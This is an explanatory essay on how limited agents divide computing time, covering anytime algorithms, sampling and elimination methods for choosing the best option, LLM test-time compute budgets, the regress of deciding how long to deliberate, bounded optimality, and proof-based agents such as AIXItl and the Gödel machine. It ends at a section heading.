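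The rule needs a change when the tasks have different deadlines. If the driver needs the route after three minutes, a firm that follows the rule from the start spends only one of those minutes on the route and saves 34 in total. Dean and Boddy's method works backwards from the last deadline. The firm can spend the final three minutes only on the loading plan, so it plans to save 7 + 6 + 4 there. For the first three minutes, each successive minute on the route would save 12, 5 and 1, while each further minute on the loading plan would save 3, 2 and 1. The firm therefore spends two of them on the route and one on the loading plan, and again saves 37 in total.

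Dividing the time can be much harder without diminishing returns. Conitzer and Sandholm describe a newspaper company planning delivery routes in three cities overnight. With five hours of computing, it should spend three on the first city and two on the second, which saves 2.5. With six hours, it should spend all six on the third city, which saves 4. The third city's program saves little until it has run for a long time, so a rule based only on savings in the next few minutes would never start it. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that finding the best division is NP-complete in general, even when the agent knows every profile exactly. They note that real algorithms often have a setup phase with no improvement, or improve again after switching to a new search technique.

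Some procedures need to know their running time in advance and give nothing useful if the agent stops them early. In the 1990s Shlomo Zilberstein and Stuart Russell showed how to build an anytime algorithm from such a procedure. The agent runs it for one minute, then restarts it with two minutes, then four, then eight, and keeps the latest finished answer. If it has to act after 14 minutes, the eight-minute run is still unfinished, so it uses the answer from the four-minute run. The answer is at least as good as the procedure would have given in a quarter of the total time. They also studied programs in which time spent on one part improves the input to the next.

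### When only one option counts

The total savings are the sum of those from the route and the loading plan. But when an agent has to choose one option, a calculation helps only if it can affect the choice.

Another example from Conitzer and Sandholm shows how this changes the division of time. A robot can dig at one of three sites or not dig at all. Not digging is worth 1. Site A holds gold worth 5 with probability 1/8, site B holds silver worth 3 with probability 1/2, and site C holds copper worth 2 with probability 1/2. An empty site is worth 0. The robot has five hours to test sites before choosing. Testing A takes two hours, and the result is right 14 times in 15. Testing B takes three hours and testing C takes two, and both results are always right.

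The robot should test B first. If it finds silver, only gold could be better, so the robot should spend the remaining two hours on A. If it finds no silver, it should test C, because copper would now be worth digging for and is much more likely than gold. This plan is worth 2.28 on average, while the best pair of tests chosen in advance, B and C, is worth 2.25. The improvement is small here, but it can be large when there are many options and each test reveals only a little.

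### Dropping options with error bars

Most evaluations are noisy, so the agent has to repeat them. The simplest method is to evaluate every option the same number of times, but this wastes time on options that soon turn out to be bad. In 1994 Oded Maron and Andrew Moore proposed a race that removes such options early, and used it to choose among machine-learning models. In 2006 Eyal Even-Dar, Shie Mannor and Yishay Mansour analysed procedures of this kind and gave bounds on the number of evaluations they need.

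In each round, the agent samples every remaining option equally often and computes its average. It puts an error bar around each average, a range that contains the option's true value with high probability. It then drops every option whose upper limit is below the leader's lower limit, and repeats until one option is left. This is the same test as checking whether bounds overlap, except that each bound now has a small chance of being wrong.

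If every sample lies between 0 and 1, a result called Hoeffding's inequality gives the width of the bar. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true value lies within

√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

of the average of n samples. For δ = 0.001 this is √(3.8/n).

Suppose an agent is comparing three plans that succeed with probability 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, and simulates each remaining plan 170 times per round. For simplicity, assume the averages match the true values. After one round, the error bars extend 0.1495 either way. The third plan's bar ends at 0.5495 and the first plan's starts at 0.5505, so the agent drops the third. It can drop the second after the ninth round, when it has simulated each of the first two plans 1,530 times. The agent runs 3,230 simulations in total, compared with 4,590 if it had kept all three plans to the end. Even if it had drawn three bars in each of ten rounds, the chance that any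 of the 30 missed the true value would be at most 3 percent.

The agent can't know beforehand how many rounds such a race will take, but with a fixed number of samples it can decide in advance when to drop options. *Rethinking Successive Rejects Algorithms* (2026) describes Successive Rejects, a method from 2010 in which the agent samples all the surviving options equally in each phase and then drops the one with the lowest average. A faster variant, successive halving, drops the worse half each time. With 16 options and 1,600 samples, the agent can use 400 samples in each of four rounds, so each remaining option gets 25 samples in the first round, then 50, 100 and 200. The two finalists get 375 samples each in total, compared with 100 under equal division. However, the original version of successive halving ranks options using only the latest round's samples, which throws away information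 that Successive Rejects keeps.

### Why small gaps take so many samples

The gap of an option is the difference between its expected utility and that of the best option. If each sample has a standard deviation of σ and the agent samples an option and the best option n times each, the difference between their averages has a standard deviation of σ√(2/n). The agent can reliably tell the two apart only when this standard deviation is well below the gap. The number of samples it needs is therefore proportional to (σ/gap)², so halving the gap quadruples the number of samples needed.

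An elimination race stops sampling each option at about the point where the agent can tell it from the best. The total is therefore roughly proportional to the sum of 1/gap² over the options that aren't best, plus a share for the best option, which the agent has to sample for as long as its closest rival. If ten options are worth 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1, their gaps are 1 to 9 and the sum is

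1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/81 = 1.54.

The closest rival accounts for 1 of this, or about two thirds. Adding 1 for the best option brings the total to 2.54. Sampling all ten options as often as the closest pair would bring it to 10, so elimination takes about a quarter as many samples. Elimination saves little if most of the options are close to the best.

### Dividing a budget to avoid mistakes

In 2000 the engineer Chun-Hung Chen and colleagues published a rule for making the agent's final choice as likely as possible to be correct. It is called optimal computing budget allocation. An option i that isn't best, with gap d_i and noise σ_i, gets a number of samples proportional to

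(σ_i / d_i)².

With equal noise, an option half as far from the best gets four times as many samples, as in the elimination race. If N_i is the number of samples for option i, the best option gets

N_b = σ_b √(sum of N_i²/σ_i² over the other options).

The best option gets many samples because an error in its average affects every comparison.

With the ten options above, a standard deviation of 5 per sample and a budget of 1,000 samples, equal division gives each option 100 samples, and the agent picks the wrong option about 8 percent of the time. The rule gives about 403 samples to the best option, 388 to the second, 97 to the third and 5 to the worst, which reduces the error rate to about 0.3 percent. Equal division would need nearly four times the budget to do as well.

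This calculation uses the true gaps, which the agent doesn't know. In practice, as *Simulation Strategies for an Efficient Local Search to solve Stochastic Scheduling Problems* (2026) describes, the agent first simulates every option a few times. It then estimates the gaps and the noise, uses the rule to divide another batch of simulations among the options, and repeats until the computing time runs out. In each round the agent treats its current estimates as true, so bad early estimates can make it simulate the wrong options.

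*AdvNet* (Shehab et al., 2026), a paper about finding faults in network protocols, compared Chen's rule with equal division and a new method of its own. It generated 50 options with normally distributed noise and repeated the test 2,000 times. With fewer than 100 samples in total, Chen's rule chose very poor options, and its choices got worse as samples were added. It had fewer than two samples per option on average, too few to estimate how noisy each option was. From 100 samples on, it improved quickly, and near 250 it was the second best of the methods tested. An agent with only a few samples per option may therefore do better to divide them equally.

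An agent that wants to know the value of every option should divide its time differently from one that needs only the best option. In *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026) consider a language model that scores answers and gives the same answer somewhat different scores each time. Their method estimates every answer's average score, so it collects more scores for the answers whose scores vary most. An agent that needs only the best answer can stop scoring an answer that is far behind, even if that answer's scores vary a lot.

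### Near-ties

If the agent divides the budget to maximize its chance of choosing correctly, it gives more samples to options that are closer in value, even though it loses less by confusing them. Halving the gap between two options quadruples the number of samples needed to tell them apart, but halves the regret from picking the wrong one. *A Simple and General Approach to top-k Selection* (2026) points out that the probability of a correct choice counts every mistake equally, while the expected loss gives more weight to bigger mistakes.

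*Economics of Selection in Ranking & Selection* (Chick, Li and Hong, 2026) calculates the expected loss when the agent knows the value of one option exactly and has to estimate the other. The expected loss is the gap between the two values times the probability of choosing the worse option. If each sample has a standard deviation of 10 and the agent takes 100 samples, the typical error of its average is 1.

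| Gap | Chance of picking the worse option | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 40% | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 23% | 0.17 |
| 1.5 | 7% | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.004 |

The expected loss is small when the gap is small, because the mistake hardly matters, and when the gap is large, because the agent rarely makes the mistake. It is never more than about 0.17σ/√n, whatever the gap, so the agent can limit it without knowing how far apart the options are.

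In the main example that Chick and colleagues use, each observation costs 1 and has a standard deviation of 100,000. Given what the agent initially believes about the unknown option, the best fixed number of observations is 207. If the true gap is 2,000, the agent will pick the worse option about 39 percent of the time, and its expected loss will be about 770. To cut the chance of a mistake to the conventional 5 percent, it would need about 6,800 observations, which would reduce its expected loss by about 670 but cost about 6,600 more.

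Checking the results after every observation works even better, because the agent can stop early when one option is clearly ahead. It needs 119 observations on average, and its total expected cost, including losses from wrong choices, falls from 419 to 195. But the number of observations varies widely from case to case, which is a problem for an agent with a hard deadline.

An agent that uses error bars should likewise choose a tolerance, the largest loss it will accept, and stop once the bars show that its choice is within that tolerance of the best. Suppose the three plans had success rates of 0.7, 0.69 and 0.4. Separating the first two would take about 152,000 simulations of each, but with a tolerance of 0.05, about 6,100 of each are enough. *Nearly Optimal Fixed-Confidence Best-Arm Identification with 1-Bit Feedback* (2026) describes a version in which the agent doubles the precision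 of its estimates in each phase, drops the options that are clearly behind, and can choose any option that remains after the last phase.

### Dividing a language model's computing time

A language model can give different answers to the same question, and a common way to improve accuracy is to sample several answers and return the most frequent. *BARS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats the possible answers as options and looks for the most probable one. The relevant gap is the difference in probability between the two most probable answers. If this gap looks large, the program stops after a run of identical answers. Otherwise, it uses its remaining samples and returns the majority answer, or gives no answer if it estimates that the gap is too small for those samples to show which answer is more probable.

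The test used Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, and a stored pool of 16 answers per question. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the program drew 22.3 percent fewer samples than a method that always draws eight, but it declined to answer 18.8 percent of the questions. On MATH, a harder set, 82.5 percent of the answers it gave were correct, but it declined to answer half of the difficult questions. Some of the improvement therefore comes from leaving out questions that are hard for the model.

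These tests used a version of the program without a proven error rate, because a guarantee takes more samples than such budgets allow. Liu and colleagues prove that even with two possible answers, the average number of samples any reliable rule needs grows with 1/gap². Limiting the chance of error to 5 percent takes 24 samples when the gap is 0.5 and 150 when it is 0.2, by the bound they use for majority votes. The guarantee is only that the rule finds the model's most frequent answer, which may be wrong.

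Xue, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling via Budgeted Multi-Attribute Verification*, divide a fixed amount of computing time for checking among candidate answers to different questions, aiming to approve as many as possible. An answer has to pass several noisy checks, and the time needed to approve it grows with the time each check takes divided by the square of the answer's margin above the pass mark. An answer with a margin of 0.4 takes a sixteenth as many checks as one with a margin of 0.1. The program therefore concentrates on the answers that seem quickest to approve and leaves close calls until last, whereas an agent looking for the single best option would spend the most time on them.

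Xue and colleagues tried this on 100 GSM8K questions, each answered once by another small model, Qwen3-8B. The fastest check looked for a readable final answer, the next had the model solve the problem again, and the slowest had it do so five times and take the majority answer. When computing time was short, dividing the checks equally led to almost no approvals, while the adaptive method approved the easier answers first. But the two main checks, which solve the problem again, use the same model that wrote the answers, so they can approve a wrong answer if the model repeats its mistake.

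The same reasoning applies to dividing attempts among questions. Questions of middling difficulty should get the most attempts, and an agent with few attempts available should give up on the hardest. If each attempt at a question succeeds with probability p, an attempt made after k others raises the chance of solving it by p(1 − p)^k. A fourth attempt adds 0.105 when p is 0.25, but only about 0.01 when p is 0.01 and 0.001 when p is 0.9. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) found at least 13 papers that instead give the most attempts to the hardest questions.

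To use this, the agent needs information about the individual questions. On the hardest set Bae tested, using a related model's past results on the same questions raised the share solved from 14 to 27 percent, with an average of 16 attempts per question. Without such information, no method Bae tried beat giving each unsolved question one attempt in turn. The improvement also nearly disappeared when the program that checked the answers accepted 5 percent of the wrong ones. Most of the evidence comes from stored answers by open models, and Bae does not settle whether the most capable reasoning models would gain as much.

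## Does deciding how long to think lead to an endless regress?

To use its computing time well, an agent has to choose which computations to run. Making that choice well also takes computation, so the agent has to decide how long to spend on it. If every choice first required deliberation, the agent could never begin.

*Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) illustrates the regress with someone deciding how much to save for retirement. At first the options are sums of money. But people make such decisions by deliberating, which they can do in different ways, so a fuller description of the problem also includes ways of deciding among the sums. A still fuller description includes ways of choosing how to decide, and the argument provides no stopping point.

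The harm from this regress depends on how long each level takes. If choosing a sum takes an hour and each further level takes a tenth as long as the one below it, the total is 1 + 0.1 + 0.01 + … hours, or about 67 minutes. If each level takes as long as the one below it, no amount of time is enough. Thorstad thinks the effort required actually rises rapidly from level to level, while the benefit soon shrinks.

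### A paradox about stopping to calculate

Schwarz argues in *Is it ever rational to calculate expected utilities?* that decision theory seems to advise against ever calculating. Suppose a traveller at a fork can go left, go right, or sit down, calculate the expected utility of each road and take the better one. Given what she believes and wants, left has an expected utility of 6 and right has 4, and calculating reduces her utility by 0.5. She therefore gets 5.5 if she goes left after calculating and 3.5 if she goes right. However likely she thinks each result is, the expected utility of calculating is at most 5.5, which is less than the 6 she would get by going left immediately.

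The argument assumes that the result of the calculation is independent of the facts that determine how good each road is. Schwarz considers cases where this fails highly unusual, because the result depends only on the traveller's own probabilities and utilities.

But some ordinary calculations are exceptions. Suppose going left is worth 10 if 181 × 457 = 82,717 and nothing otherwise, while going right is always worth 6. The traveller hasn't done the multiplication and gives the equation a probability of one half, so her expected value is 5 for left and 6 for right. If she does the multiplication, which uses up time worth 1, she expects to get 10 half the time and 6 the other half, for an average of 7 after subtracting the 1. Calculating is the best of the three options because it lets her go left exactly when left is worth 10. In this example she is working out a probability, but the total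 of a long sum can surprise her in the same way, even when she already has all the products to add up. The value of computation depends on this link between a computation's result and the value of an option.

Schwarz answers that an ideal Bayesian agent is logically omniscient, so it already knows that the equation is true and never calculates anything. Only an agent that breaks the rules of probability can gain by calculating, and he doubts that maximizing expected utility is still the right standard for such an agent. He concludes that we need a good model of limited agents before we can say when they should calculate. His answer explains why the standard theory can't recommend calculation, but it doesn't show that calculation is a mistake. Over many bets like this one, half of them on true equations, a traveller who did the multiplication would average 7, and one who always went right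 would average 6.

His other response separates acts, such as going left, from ways of deciding, such as calculating or trusting one's instincts. On this view, the traveller should compare calculating with other ways of deciding, not with going left. Suppose she meets many forks where the better road is worth 6 and the worse one 4. If her instinct is right 70 percent of the time, following it averages 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 4 = 5.4. If calculating always finds the better road, it averages 5.5 after subtracting 0.5 for the effort, or 5 after subtracting 1. So it is sometimes rational to calculate and sometimes rational to trust one's instincts.

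Schwarz isn't convinced, because the traveller may not have to choose a way of deciding before she can go left. If she does, she also has to choose a way of making that choice, and so on without end. If she can stop at some level and just choose, she could have stopped one level earlier and just gone left. At a real fork, she seems able to go left, go right or sit down to calculate.

This objection works if the traveller herself has to select the way of deciding. But the averages of 5.4 and 5.5 don't depend on whether she selected it. Someone who calculates at forks out of habit does better than someone who follows instinct out of habit, and neither faces a regress.

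### How hard it is to choose computations

The regress would matter little if choosing computations were always easy. Conitzer and Sandholm show that it isn't, using three basic problems.

One is to divide time among several tasks, as the newspaper company did with its delivery routes. The proof that this is NP-complete uses tasks whose results improve only after a setup phase, so the agent has to decide which setups are worth the time. That is as hard as the knapsack problem, in which someone fills a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable items. This kind of hardness is fairly mild in practice. With 20 tasks and 100 equal slices of time, a program can add the tasks one at a time to a table of the best result for each total amount of time, which takes about 100,000 additions. This method becomes impractical only when the number of slices is enormous.

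Choosing which option to examine first is also NP-hard when the agent will take only one of them, as with the robot that tested sites for metals. The problem remains NP-hard even if every option is worth −1, 0 or 1. Conitzer and Sandholm leave open whether the general problem is even harder.

In the remaining problem, the agent has to identify the state of the world with a limited number of tests. Their example is a robot that finds a gap in the floor, which is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Climbing down a staircase is worth 2 and jumping over a hole is worth 1. Either action would destroy the robot if it were wrong about the gap, so unless it is certain it should walk away, which is worth 0. It has three tests:

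- It can check whether it is indoors. If it is, the gap must be a staircase, but only half of staircases are indoors.
- It can drop an object and listen. A staircase always gives a sound, a canyon never does, and a hole does half the time.
- It can look for a way round. There is never a way round a canyon, and there is one round half of the staircases and holes.

If the robot has time for one test, it should check whether it is indoors, because neither of the other tests can settle the matter alone. If it has time for two, it should drop the object first. If it hears a sound, it should then check whether it is indoors, and if it hears no sound, it should look for a way round. This plan is worth 5/12, or about 0.42, while the best plan that begins with either of the other tests is worth 0.33. A robot that looked only one test ahead would start by checking whether it is indoors, and so would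 miss the best plan.

This problem is NP-hard even if the state of the world fixes the answer to every test. To confirm one state, the agent has to rule out all the others, and finding a small set of tests that does this is known to be hard. If the answers can be random, as in the robot's case, the problem is PSPACE-hard, because the agent has to plan for every sequence of answers. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes. It contains all of NP, and most researchers believe it is larger.

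Conitzer and Sandholm conclude that the policies decision theory recommends are not always feasible, but they don't conclude that agents should stop choosing their computations. Their suggestions for future work include programs that control the choice of computations, which is the next level of the regress.

A limited agent must therefore take some step without first deliberating whether to take it. The main proposals differ on which step that should be.

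### A fixed price for planning

Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, end the regress with a formula. They divide the total time for a problem into three parts:

t = t_e + t_m + t_mm.

Here t_e is the time the agent spends solving the problem, t_m is the time it spends planning how to solve it, and t_mm is the time it spends working out how long to plan. t_mm is a small constant, because the agent only puts a few numbers into a formula.

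For example, suppose a job takes 100 seconds without planning and 100/(1 + m) seconds after m seconds of planning. The agent should plan until one more second of planning would save only one second of work, which happens at m = 9. The job then takes 10 seconds, for a total of 19. In general, if a job takes W/(1 + m) seconds after m seconds of planning, the best planning time is √W − 1 seconds, provided W is at least 1.

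If evaluating this formula takes half a second, the agent saves 80.5 seconds on the 100-second job. On a job of 2.25 seconds, the best plan saves only a quarter of a second, so using the formula loses a quarter of a second overall. The agent could first check whether the job is long enough to be worth planning, but that check would take time too. The regress remains in principle, but it can waste little time. As long as the formula is correct, an agent that always uses it takes at most half a second longer than one that knew the best split from the start.

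A similar formula tells the agent when to stop a calculation that keeps improving. If the answer is worth 1 − e^(−kt) after t seconds and each second costs c, the agent should stop after

ln(k/c)/k

seconds. With k = 0.1 and c = 0.04, this is 9.16 seconds. If the cost doubles, it falls to 2.23 seconds, and if c is as large as k, the agent shouldn't start.

The weakness of this approach is that the agent has to know how much planning will help. If planning didn't help with the 100-second job, the agent would have added nine seconds for nothing. Horvitz and Breese extend the model to uncertain cases by using probabilities for the effect of planning, but the agent still has to get those probabilities, usually from experience with similar problems.

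### Judging programs instead of choices

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* proposes a different standard. Russell and Subramanian argue that a designer controls neither an agent's individual acts nor its individual computations, but only the program that produces them. The designer should therefore look for the best program that the machine can run:

l_opt = the program l in L_M with the highest V(l, M, E).

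A program l is bounded-optimal for a machine M if it maximizes V(l, M, E) over L_M, the set of all programs M can run. V(l, M, E) is the expected utility of running l on M, averaged over the environments E the agent may face.

A machine with finite memory can hold only a finite number of programs, so at least one of them must have the best expected results. For example, a computer with 8 megabytes can hold at most 2^(2^26) different programs, and at least one of these has the best expected results at chess under tournament rules. The program's results reflect all the time it spends thinking, including any time it spends deciding what to think about. The agent simply runs the program and doesn't have to justify that time.

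The definition is uninformative if the agent faces only one problem. For the robot that had to guess the last digit of the trillionth prime, the best program prints "3" without calculating. This is Schwarz's paradox again, since acting directly is better than first doing a calculation that leads to the same act. If the question varies, a program that always gives the same answer won't do well, and one that calculates can be the best.

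Russell and Subramanian show how to construct bounded-optimal agents for a simple machine. The machine has a set of rules, each with a running time and a quality, which is the expected utility of the action the rule recommends. It runs some of these rules in a fixed order and, when it has to act, takes the action recommended by the highest-quality rule that has finished. If the deadline is known, the best program is the single highest-quality rule that finishes in time. If each second of delay reduces utility by a fixed amount, the best program is the rule with the highest quality after subtracting the utility lost while it runs.

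When the deadline is uncertain, it can help to run several rules. Suppose the machine has these three, and the deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in the next 10 seconds:

| Running time | Quality | Chance of finishing if run alone | Value if run alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 0.2 | 80% | 0.16 |
| 5 seconds | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 7 seconds | 0.7 | 30% | 0.21 |

If the machine runs the 2-second rule and then the 5-second rule, it has no answer 20 percent of the time, an answer of quality 0.2 50 percent of the time, and an answer of quality 0.5 the remaining 30 percent. The expected quality is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25, the same as running the 5-second rule alone. If the 2-second rule had a quality of 0.3, the sequence would have an expected quality of 0.30 and would beat every other program.

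Russell and Subramanian tested this on a simulated mail-sorting machine that has to read each letter's postcode and sort the letter before the next one arrives. They gave it 40 neural networks that took between 1 and 40 seconds, and the slower networks read more accurately. At the most productive arrival rate, the best sequence of networks did about 7 percent better than the best single network on the same hardware. The advantage grew as arrival times varied more.

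They also define a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. In its average-case form, a program l meets it if there is some constant k such that

V(l, kM, E) ≥ V(l′, M, E) for every other program l′,

where kM is a machine k times as fast as M. The program may therefore be inefficient, as long as a fixed increase in speed makes up for it. Complexity theory ignores constant factors in the same way.

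This slack lets a designer build one program that works for every pattern of deadlines. This universal program first runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, and keeps doubling the deadline, like the anytime algorithms that Zilberstein and Russell built by restarting a procedure. With the three rules in the table, it runs the 2-second rule twice and then the 7-second rule. On a machine four times as fast, it reaches quality 0.2 after half a second and 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. The original machine, running the 2-second and 5-second rules, reaches 0.2 after 2 seconds and 0.5 after 7. The universal program's answer is always at least as good, even though its designer knew nothing about the deadline. But it needs the faster machine, which a real agent may not have.

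### Is the best program too hard to find?

An obvious objection to bounded optimality is that finding the best program may be harder than the problems the program has to solve. This can happen even with the simple machine. If the deadlines can follow any distribution, Russell and Subramanian's method for finding the best sequence takes time proportional to the total running time of all the rules, which may be enormous. They cite a proof by John Binder that any method that can only look up the distribution one point at a time needs exponentially many lookups in the worst case. They also accept that strict bounded optimality is probably hard to achieve for larger classes of program.

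One reply is that the designer has to find the program only once. If 1,000 hours of searching produces a program that saves one second per decision, the time saved equals the time spent searching after 3.6 million decisions. A search that long is reasonable for software that runs on many machines, but not for an agent that faces a few unusual choices.

Another reply is that the designer can get close to the best program by learning from experience. Russell and Subramanian prove that, for their simple machine, a program built from learned rules is at most 0.04 worse than the best program if each rule is within 0.02 of the best rule with the same running time and each estimate of a rule's quality is within 0.01 of the truth. The proof assumes that the problems are separate from one another and all come from the same distribution.

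Neither reply removes the regress entirely, because the designer is also a limited agent and has to decide how long to keep looking for a better program. But the designer usually has more time than the agent, and every improvement benefits many later decisions. An agent that rewrites its own program while it runs doesn't have this advantage. The Gödel machine, a design for a self-rewriting program, is meant to handle all the levels at once.

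### Charging for information

The theory of Ortega and colleagues has no separate level at which the agent chooses computations. The agent starts with a probability Q(x) of choosing each option x, which reflects what it knows about good choices before it starts to search. Searching changes these to new probabilities P(x). Instead of maximizing expected utility alone, the agent maximizes

Σ P(x) U(x) − (1/α) Σ P(x) log [P(x)/Q(x)].

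The first sum is the expected utility of the choice. The second measures how much information it takes to get from Q to P, and 1/α is the penalty per unit of information. If the agent doesn't search, P equals Q and the penalty is zero. If it always picks the best of a million options that were equally likely at the start, the penalty is log 1,000,000, or about 13.8, divided by α. The best compromise makes P(x) proportional to Q(x) × e^(αU(x)), so the agent favors better options but doesn't always choose the best one.

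The agent can follow this rule without calculating P. It draws an option at random from Q and accepts it with probability

e^(α(U(x) − U*)),

where U* is the highest utility any option could have. If it rejects the option, it draws another. This resembles satisficing, except that the agent may reject a good option or accept a mediocre one by chance.

Ortega and colleagues simulated this with a million options whose utilities were the squares of evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1. A random option is worth 0.33 on average. With α = 10, the agent inspects about 19 options on average and chooses one worth about 0.89. With α = 100, it inspects about 199 and chooses one worth about 0.99, whereas an exhaustive search would inspect all one million. The agent never decides how long to search, because it stops when it accepts an option. It also searches longer when more is at stake, since multiplying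 every utility by ten has the same effect as multiplying α by ten.

However, someone still has to set α and U*, and a poor choice of U* can greatly increase the number of draws. If the best option is worth 0.9 but the agent sets U* to 1, then with α = 100 it needs about 22,000 times as many draws as it would with the right value. The procedure reduces the number of options the agent evaluates, but it assumes that the agent can find each option's utility in a fixed number of steps, so it doesn't help if a single evaluation takes too long. The charge for information also may not match the time or energy that a particular machine uses.

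The philosopher Thomas Icard has studied a related idea, often called resource rationality, which judges ways of thinking by their results minus a penalty for the resources they use. In a 2018 article, he asks when an approximately Bayesian agent would be rational by this standard, and illustrates his answer with a penalty inspired by thermodynamics.

### Different standards for acts and deliberation

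Some theorists accept that there are infinitely many levels and ask whether further levels eventually stop changing the problem. As Thorstad reports, the economist Barton Lipman showed in 1991 that they can, because adding levels eventually produces a problem that already contains every act and every way of deciding. This typically takes uncountably many levels, more than there are whole numbers. A rational agent would take the best option in that final problem. In a different model, Philippe Mongin found in 2000 that a solution exists only if the agent's way of deliberating leads to the same act whatever the state of the world, which would make deliberation pointless. Thorstad objects that even where a solution exists, such a problem has little to do with the ones that limited agents face.

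He connects the regress to another puzzle, which he calls the problem of rational irrationality. Someone who needs a hotel room for a conference decides to take the first one that costs less than $150, is within five miles, has at least three stars and includes breakfast. This is a sensible way to choose a room, but it makes her reject an excellent one for $100 because it is six miles away, and take a barely adequate one near the top of her price range. She seems to have decided rationally but acted irrationally.

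Herbert Simon's answer was that behaviour is rational in the relevant sense if it results from appropriate deliberation, so her booking is rational after all. Thorstad thinks this view leaves real mistakes unrecognised. His example is a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5. Experiments suggest that people sense the risk of error, since they take longer and feel less sure than with similar puzzles that have no tempting wrong answer. Letting a quick answer stand may also be a good policy, because checking every one would take too much effort. But the answer is still wrong, and betting on it would be a mistake.

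Another response is to lower the standard, so that an act is rational if it is good enough. The philosopher Jon Elster suggested that this also stops the regress, because at some level the agent can settle for a satisfactory choice. Thorstad replies that satisficing doesn't avoid deliberation. The agent has to decide what counts as satisfactory and in what order to look at the options, and people often deliberate about both. A lower standard would also permit a homeowner to refuse a higher price that came with no extra delay or risk, because the lower price is good enough.

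Thorstad proposes judging each level separately by the same demanding standard. A booking is rational if no other booking has a higher expected utility, and a way of choosing hotels is rational if no other way has a higher expected utility once the time and effort it takes are included. The hotel guest can therefore use the best method and still make the wrong booking.

On this view, the regress is a series of separate problems. Each can have its own solution, and the agent doesn't have to solve them all before it acts. At higher levels, the best solution may be not to deliberate, because deliberating would take more time and effort than it was worth. People probably face only the first few levels, since they can't respond to considerations about the rest. They also don't need to calculate explicitly to control their thinking, because a feeling of doubt can be enough to make them check an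 answer.

This avoids an infinite task, but it doesn't settle which way of deciding to use. For the traveller who meets many forks, the best way depends on how often her instinct is right and how long calculating takes, and she can learn both only from experience.

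## Can an agent choose by formal proof, and what can it do when no proof is found?

An agent that can prove one option dominates another doesn't have to evaluate either. In the early 2000s the computer scientists Marcus Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber each designed an agent that uses formal proofs for much more than this. A formal proof is a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule, so a program can check it.

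### Programs that never overrate themselves

Hutter started from an ideal agent called AIXI. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because the calculation never finishes. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter describes AIXItl, a version that considers only programs that are at most l bits long and take at most t steps per action.

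Each candidate program outputs an action and a claimed value, which is the reward the agent can supposedly expect if it lets this program choose its actions. A useless program could claim a billion, so AIXItl admits a program only if there is a proof that its claims never exceed the true expected reward, as AIXI would calculate it. The agent then works as follows:

1. It goes through every string of a chosen length, l_P bits, and keeps those that are valid proofs that some program never overrates itself.
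2. It discards programs longer than l bits.
3. Before each action, it runs every remaining program for up to t steps, and gives a claimed value of 0 to any that hasn't finished.
4. It takes the action from the program with the highest claimed value, observes what happens, and goes back to step 3.

The claimed values are lower bounds, and the agent follows the program with the highest one, which is weaker than proving that its choice is best. Suppose one program has a claimed value of 5 and a true value of 5, while another has a claimed value of 2 and a true value of 9. AIXItl follows the first program and never determines the second's true value. To prove that its choice was best, it would also need an upper bound on the other program's value, as in Berliner's B* search.

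Hutter proved that AIXItl always finds a claimed value at least as high as that of any program that is within the limits and has a short enough proof. But the number of preparation steps is proportional to l_P² × 2^(l_P), and the number of steps per action is proportional to 2^l × t. If programs have at most 100 bits (less than 13 letters of text) and each runs for a millionth of a second, trying them all takes about 40 quadrillion years per action. Checking the proofs takes even longer, because a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program.

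Hutter lists other limitations. A program may choose well but be unable to justify a high rating of itself in time. There may also be no short proof that a program never overrates itself, even when this is true. Switching between programs can also cause trouble, because one program may have to continue a plan that another began, like a chess player taking over a stranger's game.

### A machine that rewrites itself

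Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs. It starts with an ordinary method for acting in its environment and a proof searcher. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, what it knows about the environment, and its utility function, which counts the time it spends searching. When the searcher comes up with a possible rewrite, the machine carries it out only after proving a target theorem of the form

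u(switch at time t₁) > u(don't switch at time t₁).

Here u is the expected utility from t₁ onwards. The time t₁ is slightly in the future because checking the proof and switching take time. If the machine doesn't switch, it keeps running its present code, which continues to search for other rewrites. The theorem therefore compares switching now with searching longer.

Schmidhuber points out that the machine doesn't have to compute either utility, only prove which is higher. Suppose a machine has 1,000 steps left and earns 1 unit of utility per step, and a rewrite would raise this to 2 without affecting the proof search. After k more steps, the search may find a better program that earns r per step. If the machine switches to the rewrite now, it earns 2k + r(1,000 − k), and if it waits, it earns k + r(1,000 − k). Switching is better by k, whatever r and k are. If the search finds nothing,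 switching earns 2,000 and waiting earns 1,000. The machine can prove that it should switch without predicting what the search will find, just as the traveller could choose the train without knowing whether the ferry would sail.

If the rewrite deletes the proof searcher, the unknown part no longer cancels. Switching then earns 2,000, while waiting earns 4,600 if, after 100 steps, the search finds a program that earns 5 per step. To compare the two, the machine would need information about what its search is likely to find.

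Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem covers every rewrite the machine makes in this way. If the utility function can be written formally and the axioms are consistent, making the rewrite has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce another one. The proof is short because waiting already includes every rewrite the searcher might find later. The theorem is narrower than its name suggests, since it compares the rewrite with what this particular searcher would go on to find, not with every possible program. Consistent axioms can also be false, and if they misdescribe the hardware or the environment, the machine can prove that a harmful rewrite is good.

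### Sharing time among proof searches

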